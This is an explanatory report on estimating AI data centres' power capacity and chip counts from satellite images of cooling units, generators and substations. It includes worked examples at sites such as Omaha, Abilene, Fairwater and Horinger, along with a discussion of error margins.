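# Monitoring AI data centres by satellite: what images reveal about scale and hardware, and what stays invisible

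## What can a satellite see of an AI data centre?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computer chips specialised for AI, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use these sites to train AI models, by running a very large number of calculations over data, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or chip owner and are near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. The largest site in the database is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computers can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts) of electricity. A thousand megawatts, or one gigawatt (GW), is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's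 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects about 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

Satellite images fill some of the gaps in what owners publish about AI data centres. Roofs hide the chips, but most of the equipment that cools and powers them stands outdoors, and much of it is large enough to count from orbit.

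### Why the cooling stands outdoors

A chip uses electricity to switch transistors on and off, and the energy ends up as heat in the silicon and wiring. The signals that leave the building by optical fibre carry away negligible energy. A site whose computers draw 100 MW therefore has to remove very nearly 100 MW of heat for as long as they run.

Fans and air conditioning can remove the heat from an ordinary data centre, but AI chips sit too close together for air to carry their heat away fast enough. They are packed this way because they have to exchange data quickly. One standard cabinet, or rack, from the chip maker Nvidia holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over 2 metres tall and covers about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data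 centers*. In these racks, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the computer hall.

Equipment outside then releases the heat to the atmosphere, usually in one of two ways. An air-cooled chiller is a boxed refrigeration unit with fans that draw outside air over its hot coils. A cooling tower exposes warm water to the outside air, and the water that evaporates cools the rest. The tower works with a water-cooled chiller, a refrigeration unit that usually stands indoors. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers need open air because they give off too much hot air or vapour to blow out through the sides of a building.

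### Power and compute

IT power is the electricity that a site's computers can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting, and losses in power conversion. Dividing total facility power by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners, unless evidence about a particular site supports a different value. Companies more often publish an ordinary PUE, which is the same ratio for energy used over a period, typically a year. It tends to be a little lower than peak PUE because a hot summer day requires more cooling than an average day. Google's ordinary PUE was 1.09 in 2025.

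The site's cooling capacity, the heat its cooling equipment can remove, lies between its IT power and its total facility power, because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Analysts usually estimate IT power from cooling capacity, because they can count cooling units from above. All three figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

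Chips differ so much that compute, their calculating capacity, needs its own unit. An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

Suppose a site holds 40,000 B200 chips and has 80 MW of IT power. Its compute is 40,000 × 2.5 = 100,000 H100-equivalents. With a peak PUE of 1.3, its total facility power is 80 × 1.3 = 104 MW. The same number of Ascend 910C chips would provide 30,400 H100-equivalents.

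Real sites show the same effect. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more IT power than OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000). Across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, total facility power is 20.4 GW, 1.3 times the total IT power of 15.7 GW.

### Three features that identify a site

The halls that hold the chips are very large and flat, often with white or pale roofs, so from above they look much like warehouses. Epoch AI tells them apart from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how each of these looks in an image. A building of the right size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably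 a warehouse.

Cooling towers appear as rectangular blocks in rows or clusters, each with a few large circular fan openings. The tower fans at one Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 metres across. Air-cooled chillers look more like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top; at Abilene, each unit has 24. Either kind may stand beside the building or on its roof, and some sites, such as the original Colossus in Memphis, have both.

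Backup generators, usually diesel, take over if the main power supply fails. They show up as long, thin, pale boxes in regular rows along the side of a hall. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, though they may have exhaust stacks. The plans for one of the data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. Some sites also generate their main supply with gas turbines, which are bigger than the backup units and have cylindrical exhaust stacks that appear as circles in the image.

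A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid. In the United States it is typically an open grey concrete lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers. A sharp enough image also shows the power lines that run into it. A similar lot without transformers is probably a switchyard, which only reroutes power. The cables from the substation to the hall may run underground, so an analyst cannot always trace the connection. A substation next to a data centre may serve neighbouring sites instead.

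These patterns come mostly from American sites and vary by country. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, recognisable by the cables coming out of them. Operators in the Gulf may also put substations indoors to protect them from the heat. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that an enclosure also surrounds the backup generators at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The cooling equipment there is still visible on the roofs.

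Cooling equipment also distinguishes AI data centres from ordinary ones. The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In an image from August 2026, Cottier and Bye found cooling towers and chillers crowded onto the roofs in the south zone. In the north zone, one roof had three towers and a few small chillers, and the neighbouring roof had nothing they could make out. They concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

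The test can also miss AI data centres. Amazon's standard data centre building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space. Smaller data centres inside existing office or industrial buildings may show none of the three features, so the Federation's guide covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

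### Which sensors show what

The detail in an image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across spans about 18 pixels at a resolution of 30 cm but fits inside a single pixel at 10 metres. The Federation puts the threshold for recognising a data centre's main features at 50 cm, and both it and Epoch AI want 30 cm or sharper for the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

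| Sensor | Pixel width | What it resolves | How often it returns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | Cooling units, larger fans, generators, transformers | Up to 15 times a day for the largest fleets; every 1 to 5 days for many single satellites | About $20–33 per km² for a new image |
| Sentinel-2 (optical) | 10 m | Cleared land, building outlines, roofs | About every 5 days | Free |
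| Thermal (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | Heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations | One satellite of this type so far; its owner plans up to 20 looks a day | Sold to order |
| Radar | Under 1 m in the finest modes | Buildings and large metal structures, by day or night | Daily or better for the larger fleets | From about $450 an image |
| Pollution (TEMPO) | 2 × 4.5 km | Exhaust from a large gas power plant | Hourly in daylight, over the contiguous United States | Free |

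Optical images record reflected sunlight and look like photographs. The highest return rate in the table is a best case from Maxar's *Satellite Imagery*, a sales page for the company's WorldView Legion satellites. EOSDA's *High Resolution Imagery Price List* gives the same rate for the 35 cm satellites of BlackSky, another American operator. Images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European public satellites, cannot show a generator, but anyone can use the archive to date when a builder cleared a field or finished a roof.

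Thermal images record the heat that surfaces give off, so they can also be taken at night. They used to be far too coarse for single buildings. The American Landsat satellites pass every 8 days and measure heat in pixels 100 metres wide, according to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026). A big data hall covers only a few such pixels. The British company SatVu's HotSat-2, which has 3.5-metre pixels, went into commercial service in June 2026 (SatNews, 2026). SatVu (2025) had already released an image at that resolution showing the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas.

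Radar satellites send out their own signal and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to read than photographs.

Pollution sensors measure gases in the air and cannot show a building. TEMPO, a NASA instrument in a fixed position above the equator, measures these gases across North America, over areas several kilometres wide. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used two-week averages of its cloud-free readings to identify the exhaust of the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. Similar instruments in lower orbits cover the rest of the world once a day.

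Cloud is the main obstacle for every sensor in the table except radar. A buyer can wait for the next pass, which soon follows, but cloud can leave long gaps in coverage over rainy regions. LandInfo (2026), an American reseller, promises no more than 15 per cent cloud in a new Vantor image and charges extra for a limit of 10 or 5 per cent.

A new 30 cm image costs $32.50 per square kilometre on the same price list, with a minimum order of 25 square kilometres from Vantor or 100 from Airbus. The cheapest order is therefore about $810 from Vantor or $3,250 from Airbus, although the Abilene site covers only about 3.5 square kilometres. Vantor's 30 cm images cost 80 per cent more in some high-demand regions. Smaller orders are possible elsewhere. SkyFi's *Buy Satellite & Geospatial Data* lists new optical images from $200 and archive images from $15.

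The Federation calls recent sharp images "often prohibitively expensive". That is fair for a volunteer or a local campaign, but an investor or a government can easily afford them, and following one site takes few images. Epoch AI's record of Horinger, a site that has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, runs from the first land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026 and includes seven high-resolution images. Seven new 30 cm images at LandInfo's basic Vantor price would cost less than $6,000.

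Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites because they fly much lower. Some of the clearest views of American data centres come from Vexcel, a company that photographs the ground from aeroplanes, and SkyFi sells aerial images from $35. In March 2025 a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, photographed the gas turbines at Colossus from the side, which makes them much easier to recognise. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to work out whether a site is running yet and exactly which cooling machines it has. But a state can refuse aircraft access to its airspace. Satellites can pass over any country without permission, so they are usually the only option for outsiders studying sites in China or the Gulf.

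### Who uses the images and who sells them

Epoch AI is the main public user of satellite images of AI data centres. It combines them with building permits and company statements, and publishes the results for free. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group with long experience of reading images of nuclear sites, has applied the same skills to data centres. Its guide was written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's database, and it draws on Epoch AI's annotated images, so the two sources are not fully independent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also tracks data centres by satellite but sells its findings to companies.

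News organisations use satellite images mostly to show change on the ground. The Washington Post published images showing American data centres spreading over farmland and desert, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reported that Al Jazeera's open-source investigators followed an AI campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase about 15 months later.

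Vantor, the American satellite imagery company formerly called Maxar, now markets data centre monitoring as a separate product. Its *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) is a pitch to investors, builders, operators and electricity utilities. Airbus, the European aerospace company, sells radar images and optical images at 30 cm, 50 cm and 1.5 metres, all listed in its *Explore satellite imagery and services available*. Planet, another American company, sells frequent images from its SkySat satellites, directly and through SkyFi.

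## How is power capacity estimated from cooling equipment?

When an owner has not published a site's power, Epoch AI can estimate it from the site's cooling equipment. A data centre cannot run its computers for long without cooling them, so its cooling capacity sets a ceiling on its IT power. That ceiling is usually not far above the actual IT power, because cooling equipment is expensive and owners have little reason to install far more than they need. The analyst works out from an image how much heat each machine can remove, then allows for the heat that does not come from computers.

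### From fans to megawatts

The analyst starts with the type of cooling unit, because the model has one equation for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. A tower removes much more heat with the same amount of air, because evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs as much heat as warming about 240 kilograms of air by 10 °C.

The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint. In a 30 cm image, a one-pixel error on a 5.5-metre fan changes the measured diameter by about 5 per cent and the calculated area, which largely determines how much air the fan can move, by about 11 per cent.

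To convert these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which list each product's physical features and how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI then fitted a regression, a line of best fit that gives the typical capacity of a unit with particular features. For an air-cooled chiller, for example, the line relates the number of fans to the capacity in megawatts. The relationship is strong because removing more heat requires moving more air, which takes more or larger fans.

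Two formulas then give the power of the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lights. A rule of thumb from SemiAnalysis is that 60 to 80 per cent of the electricity that does not go to computers runs the cooling system, and the rest goes to electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power uses another 40 MW, 8 to 16 MW of it for purposes other than cooling. If those 8 to 16 MW all end up as heat inside the building, the cooling equipment has to remove 108 to 116 MW, so the cooling overhead is 1.08 to 1.16. That range suits air-cooled chillers, whose rated capacity leaves out the heat from their own motors. The overhead is higher for a cooling tower, which also has to remove the heat from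 the indoor chiller it serves.

Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 is the average of two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, a data centre standards body, for sites over 30 MW, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for sites with Nvidia AI chips. The true value depends on the cooling equipment, since air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two. When the analyst starts from cooling, the PUE value affects only the second formula.

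### A worked example: Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with an image of one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Seven cooling towers stand beside the building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. According to Epoch AI, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW.

An air pollution permit also covers the towers, because droplets that escape from them leave fine particles in the air. The permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*. The *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environmental regulator, NDEE, lists the towers' maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute.

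Epoch AI converts the flow to heat with standard industry factors. Three gallons per minute count as one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour (4,396 watts).

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures are within 1 per cent of each other. The conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by 12 °F, the same flow would carry away 20 per cent more heat, so the permit is firmer evidence of the water flow than of the heat removed.

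However, the comparison is flawed because the 144,480 gallons per minute in the permit is the flow for 14 towers at two buildings, and the image shows only seven. NDEE lists 28 cells, which are tower sections with one fan each, at 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. One building has half of these, for a flow of 72,240 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 105.9 MW. Either the model overstated the building's capacity by a factor of two, or 210.5 MW is its result for both buildings and Epoch AI mistakenly attributed it to one.

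The second explanation is more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, or about 95 MW in total at the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google. A building that draws 95 MW would not need 210 MW of cooling. The backup generators also fit the lower figure. The permit lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings, which together burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW at full load. Large diesel generators convert roughly 35 to 40 per cent of that into electricity, or 103 to 118 MW per building.

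Even 105.9 MW is more heat than a building drawing 95 MW can produce, so the towers must have spare capacity. Operators commonly install an extra unit in case one breaks down. If one of the seven towers is a spare, the other six can remove 90.7 MW, which lies between the IT power and the total facility power, as it should. Counting all seven towers and dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.15 would give 92 MW of IT power, 17 per cent above Epoch AI's figure.

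### How large the errors are

The model can be wrong even if an analyst identifies and measures every cooling unit correctly, because a unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it. According to Epoch AI, the specifications suggest that the true capacity can range from half to twice the model's prediction. The technology news site TechSpot attributes this range to fan speed; a fan at half speed moves about half as much air.

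The capacity of a dry cooler, which blows air over pipes of hot water, also depends on the extremes of the local climate, according to the *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* from Trane, a large manufacturer of cooling equipment. Pipes at 50 °C are 20 °C hotter than the air on a 30 °C day but only 10 °C hotter on a 40 °C day, when the unit sheds about half as much heat. The same machine can therefore support more computers in Wisconsin than in Texas.

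Spare chillers can make the estimate too high. Trane suggests running them alongside the others, each below its maximum. In one of its examples, a chiller that could provide 850 tons of cooling runs at 730. Counting every unit at its maximum would overstate that site's cooling load by about 16 per cent.

The errors Epoch AI has found in practice are smaller than a factor of two. The table converts each of Epoch AI's error figures into a range for a site that the model estimates at 100 MW.

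| Basis of the error figure | Error | Range for an estimate of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' specifications | Up to a factor of 2 either way | 50–200 MW |
| Further analysis of IT power estimates | Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | 71–140 MW |
| Comparison with reference values | Model gives 77–118% of the reference value | 85–130 MW |

The narrowest range is also the least reliable. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and describes its estimates for those as near-perfect. Omaha is presumably one of them, and its estimate matches the permit only if the model's 210.5 MW covers both buildings. The other reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power worked out from the number of chips. Epoch AI also tuned the model on the reference data after initially finding larger errors. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than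 new cases. The range of 71 to 140 MW is therefore a better guide for a new site, though one estimate in five would still fall outside it.

The range of estimates can be wider for a site with a complicated mix of equipment. The original Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for it ran from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW.

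Epoch AI described the error margins on its capacity estimates as "surprisingly narrow" when it launched its database. The estimates can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one, but cooling alone is not enough to rank a 100 MW site against a 130 MW one. Comparisons within one site are more reliable. If two buildings have the same type of chiller, any error in the capacity per chiller is the same for both, so an analyst can be fairly sure that twice as many chillers means about twice the cooling.

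### Cooling that the model misreads or misses

The largest known error came from misidentifying the type of cooling unit. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower equation to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow outside air over closed pipes and evaporate no water.

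Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a building with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, along its sides. The fans cool water in a closed loop that Microsoft fills once, and they do so only by transferring the water's heat to the air. From above, rows of fans that size are easy to mistake for cooling towers.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates the first building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure. Its listed sources are company statements, regulatory filings, satellite images and chip data, but not the cooling model. Microsoft reported a capacity of 337.6 MW for the site, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*. Misidentifying the type of cooling therefore caused a roughly fourfold error, far more than the usual uncertainty in the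 capacity of a correctly identified unit.

The wrong figure also helps resolve the puzzle at Omaha. If Epoch AI counted the same 172 fans, its model assigned about 8.7 MW to each. The Omaha permit implies 7.6 MW for a slightly smaller fan, or 9.3 MW when scaled to the area of a Fairwater fan. If the model had assigned 210.5 MW to the 14 fans at a single Omaha building, the same rate per unit of fan area would have put Fairwater above 3 GW.

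Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside to count. Analysts have to estimate its power capacity from other evidence, such as generator permits. This is a significant gap because Amazon is one of the biggest owners of AI data centres. Analysts can still recognise the building by its shape. Epoch AI confirmed that a site in Madison County, Mississippi, belonged to Amazon by comparing it with an Amazon site it had already found in Indiana.

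### Checking the estimate against other equipment

A site's power equipment gives a separate estimate of its capacity. Substations are useful because all the site's grid power passes through them. At Colossus, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred about the same for a second because it covered a similar area. The utility's own figure for the second was also 150 MW, although the first ended up supplying 142 MW. Comparing areas worked here because both substations belonged to the same utility and served the same site.

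Images show how many backup generators a site has, and air permits list how powerful each one is. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres, so it cannot be used as an estimate without other evidence.

Permits also cover equipment that has not been installed yet. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* gave notice of a proposed permit for 24 more cooling towers and 76 more large generators at the Omaha site. If the new towers match the existing ones, they could remove about 360 MW of heat. The first two buildings have seven towers each, so 24 would be enough for three more buildings, though Epoch AI forecasts only two more by mid-2028. The company may change its plans, since a permit would not oblige it to install the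 equipment.

Epoch AI has figures from six sources for total facility power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others come from Epoch AI's models of cooling and chips. After comparing them, Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest figure is 1.37 times the lowest, so even at one of the best-documented sites in the world, the spread across six sources is similar to the usual error of a single estimate.

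The grid connection supports a figure near the lower end. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records two substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW. Together they could supply 1,200 MW, or 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. Epoch AI judged the smaller substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they could draw 294 MW. An expansion of the substation in 2024 or the site's own power plant may make up the difference.

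That plant burns natural gas, and its turbines are visible beside the second building. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found an initial capacity of 360 MW in the permit documents. This is enough for only about two and a half buildings, so an analyst who took the turbines as the main supply would greatly underestimate the site's power capacity. If a data centre had no grid connection, its turbines would limit its power.

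Chip counts provide another check. Epoch AI expected the first building to hold 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which need about 2.1 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and network. That comes to 105 MW of IT power, and multiplying by the peak PUE of 1.4 gives the chosen 147 MW. Epoch AI considers chip counts more reliable than cooling, but they are harder to obtain.

In September 2026 an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This is 2 per cent below Epoch AI's earlier figure of 105 MW. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not a fully independent test of the method, because the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported 103 MW per building and Epoch AI had used Crusoe's statements in its research. Epoch AI now uses 103 MW for each building, or 824 MW for all eight.

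### Capacity and actual consumption

All of these methods estimate how much power a site could use. The fans and generators look the same in an ordinary image whether the computers are busy or idle, and operators install some equipment months before the chips, so analysts need other signs to tell whether a site is operating.

Data centres use much less power on average than their capacity. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 very large American data centres that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. They assumed that average consumption was 58 per cent of total facility capacity in their central case, and between 48 and 70 per cent in other cases. This gives about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity over the year, with a range of 68 to 99. The percentages are assumptions based on modelling,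 not meter readings from the sites.

These are lower than the 60 to 80 per cent that Epoch AI gives as typical for AI data centres, but the two groups of sites differ. Those in the study by Guidi and colleagues averaged about 40 MW and included ordinary cloud data centres, whose workload may vary more than that of a site training AI models.

At Abilene, 824 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 give a total capacity of about 1,150 MW. Average consumption would be roughly 690 to 920 MW using Epoch AI's percentages, or 550 to 810 MW using those of Guidi and colleagues. Anyone estimating the site's annual electricity use would have to choose between these ranges, and a more accurate chiller count would not help them choose.

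## How do analysts infer the chips inside?

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre, and the same kind of roof can cover Nvidia's newest chips or much older ones. An analyst who has estimated a site's IT power therefore still has to work out which chips use it, mostly from sales data and company records.

Epoch AI starts with the site's owner. It estimates which chips the large companies have bought and when, and assumes that a chip goes into service about one quarter after its sale. If a Google site started operating in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that it holds a mix of two generations of Google's own AI chips, the TPU v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200. Satellite images help date the building. An error of a few months in that date can change the answer if the owner is moving to a new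 generation of chip, but otherwise matters little.

Epoch AI based its purchase estimates for xAI (now SpaceXAI), and for part of Amazon's holdings, on analysis of the companies' data centres. Using those estimates to infer what the same data centres contain would be circular, so Epoch AI relies only on purchase data it obtained in other ways.

In a few cases, the company discloses information about the chips. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate site in Abilene, published a chip count for it in a 2024 report, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus sites.

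### From megawatts to chips

When the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI divides the site's IT power by the power that each chip needs:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power one chip draws by itself, according to its maker. The server overhead accounts for the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead covers computer equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack. For that rack, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so the server overhead is about 1.53. Epoch AI also uses the combined figure of 1.74 for chips from other makers.

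Epoch AI estimates the total facility power of each Abilene building at 147 MW, which corresponds to 105 MW of IT power. Its allowance of about 2.1 kW per chip includes overhead for both the facility and the other IT equipment, so the chip alone draws about 1.2 kW.

105,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 50,000 chips

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in calculations on 8-bit numbers (numbers stored in eight binary digits), the format it believes most training runs for the leading models use. An H100 can do 1.979 quadrillion of these operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because it includes the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and does not apply to most work. A B200, the chip in the GB200 rack, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. One Abilene building therefore has about 50,000 × 2.5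 = 125,000 H100-equivalents, and eight have about a million, close to Epoch AI's published 1,019,000.

This agreement doesn't show that each building holds 50,000 chips, because the 147 MW was calculated from that chip count. Power estimates for a building range from 139 to 190 MW, which would mean 47,000 to 65,000 chips. The choice of PUE matters less. At a PUE of 1.3, which Epoch AI elsewhere calls typical, 147 MW would support about 54,000 chips.

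Nvidia's product names can also mislead analysts. A GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200s, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. Epoch AI has found that when people in the industry say 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. The power estimate helps show which is meant. If Abilene had 50,000 superchips per building, each building would need 210 MW of IT power, far more than any of the estimates.

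### What a wrong guess does

Suppose an analyst estimated the 105 MW correctly but did not know that Abilene has B200s. Nvidia rates the older H100 at 0.7 kilowatts, or 5.6 kilowatts for eight, and a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, so the server overhead is 10.2 ÷ 5.6 = 1.82. With the IT overhead included, each H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 1.5 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for Horinger.

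| Chip assumed | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips in 105 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.1 kW | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 70,000 | 53,000 |

An analyst who wrongly assumed H100s would overestimate the number of chips by over 40 per cent and underestimate compute by over 40 per cent, or a factor of about 1.7. That error is larger than the one in Epoch AI's power estimates, which are usually within a factor of 1.4, and the two can compound.

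People who follow the industry know which chips are at Abilene, but the chips at some other sites are uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a campus in Inner Mongolia whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Ascend 910Cs and estimates the site's capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW of IT power. If the chips were B200s, the same power would support about 263,000 H100-equivalents. American export controls make B200s less likely, but counting cooling units could not rule them out.

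Analysts can also disagree about how many chips a site holds when they know the type. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August 2025. It put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 chips in GB200 racks, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. With Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 kilowatts per chip and a cooling overhead of 1.08 to 1.16, the same chillers would support only 82,000 to 88,000 chips. SemiAnalysis may have meant its 110,000 as an upper limit.

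### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of the method because Huawei has published little about the site's capacity, but there is little doubt about who made its chips. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and according to Cottier and Bye, its documents indicate that the campus uses "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models. They counted and measured the cooling units on four finished buildings in the west and south zones, and estimated that the buildings could support 286 MW of IT power in total.

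Press accounts of Epoch AI's full report on the site mention two checks on that figure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* both give 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. These lie on either side of 286 MW, but a substation has to supply the cooling as well as the computers. Computers drawing 286 MW would bring the total to 400 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 343 MW at 1.2. Neither account says which buildings the substation serves. If it serves all four, it could support about 217 MW of IT power at the higher PUE and 253 MW at the lower one.

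The lower of those figures is close to Epoch AI's figure for the same four buildings. Because the buildings may not be full, Epoch AI multiplies their 286 MW capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area development zone. That gives 217 MW. Only three of the buildings are running, so the capacity in operation is lower still.

| Stage | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents |
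|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling installed, if every rack were in use | 4 | 286 MW | No published figure |
| Operating since August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Expected by late December 2026 | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| Projected for February 2028 | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Moving fans provided most of the evidence that the three buildings are running. A satellite camera records the colours of an image at slightly different moments, so a turning fan blade leaves coloured "ghosts" beside it. Epoch AI saw these ghosts at the first building in June 2025, at the second in May 2026 and at the third in August 2026. At the first, it also saw what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers. The second had cooling towers by March 2026, but Epoch AI did not yet count it as running because there was no vapour and a crane still stood over the building.

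The fourth building showed no sign of operation. A local government notice recorded its completion in September 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers. The fifth was still under construction in August, so Epoch AI estimated its date from how long similar buildings took. One report suggests that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats that as unconfirmed and leaves it out of the projection.

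To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that four months pass between sale and installation. On that basis, the first building holds mostly 910Cs with some older 910Bs, and the other two hold only 910Cs, for a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kilowatts each, which is plausible. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 of the 910Cs, draws around 560 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip.

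Huawei had sold enough chips to fill the site. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used roughly one in nine. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* separately puts 2025 shipments at 653,000. The two estimates are compatible, since the first also covers the following quarter and any sales before 2025.

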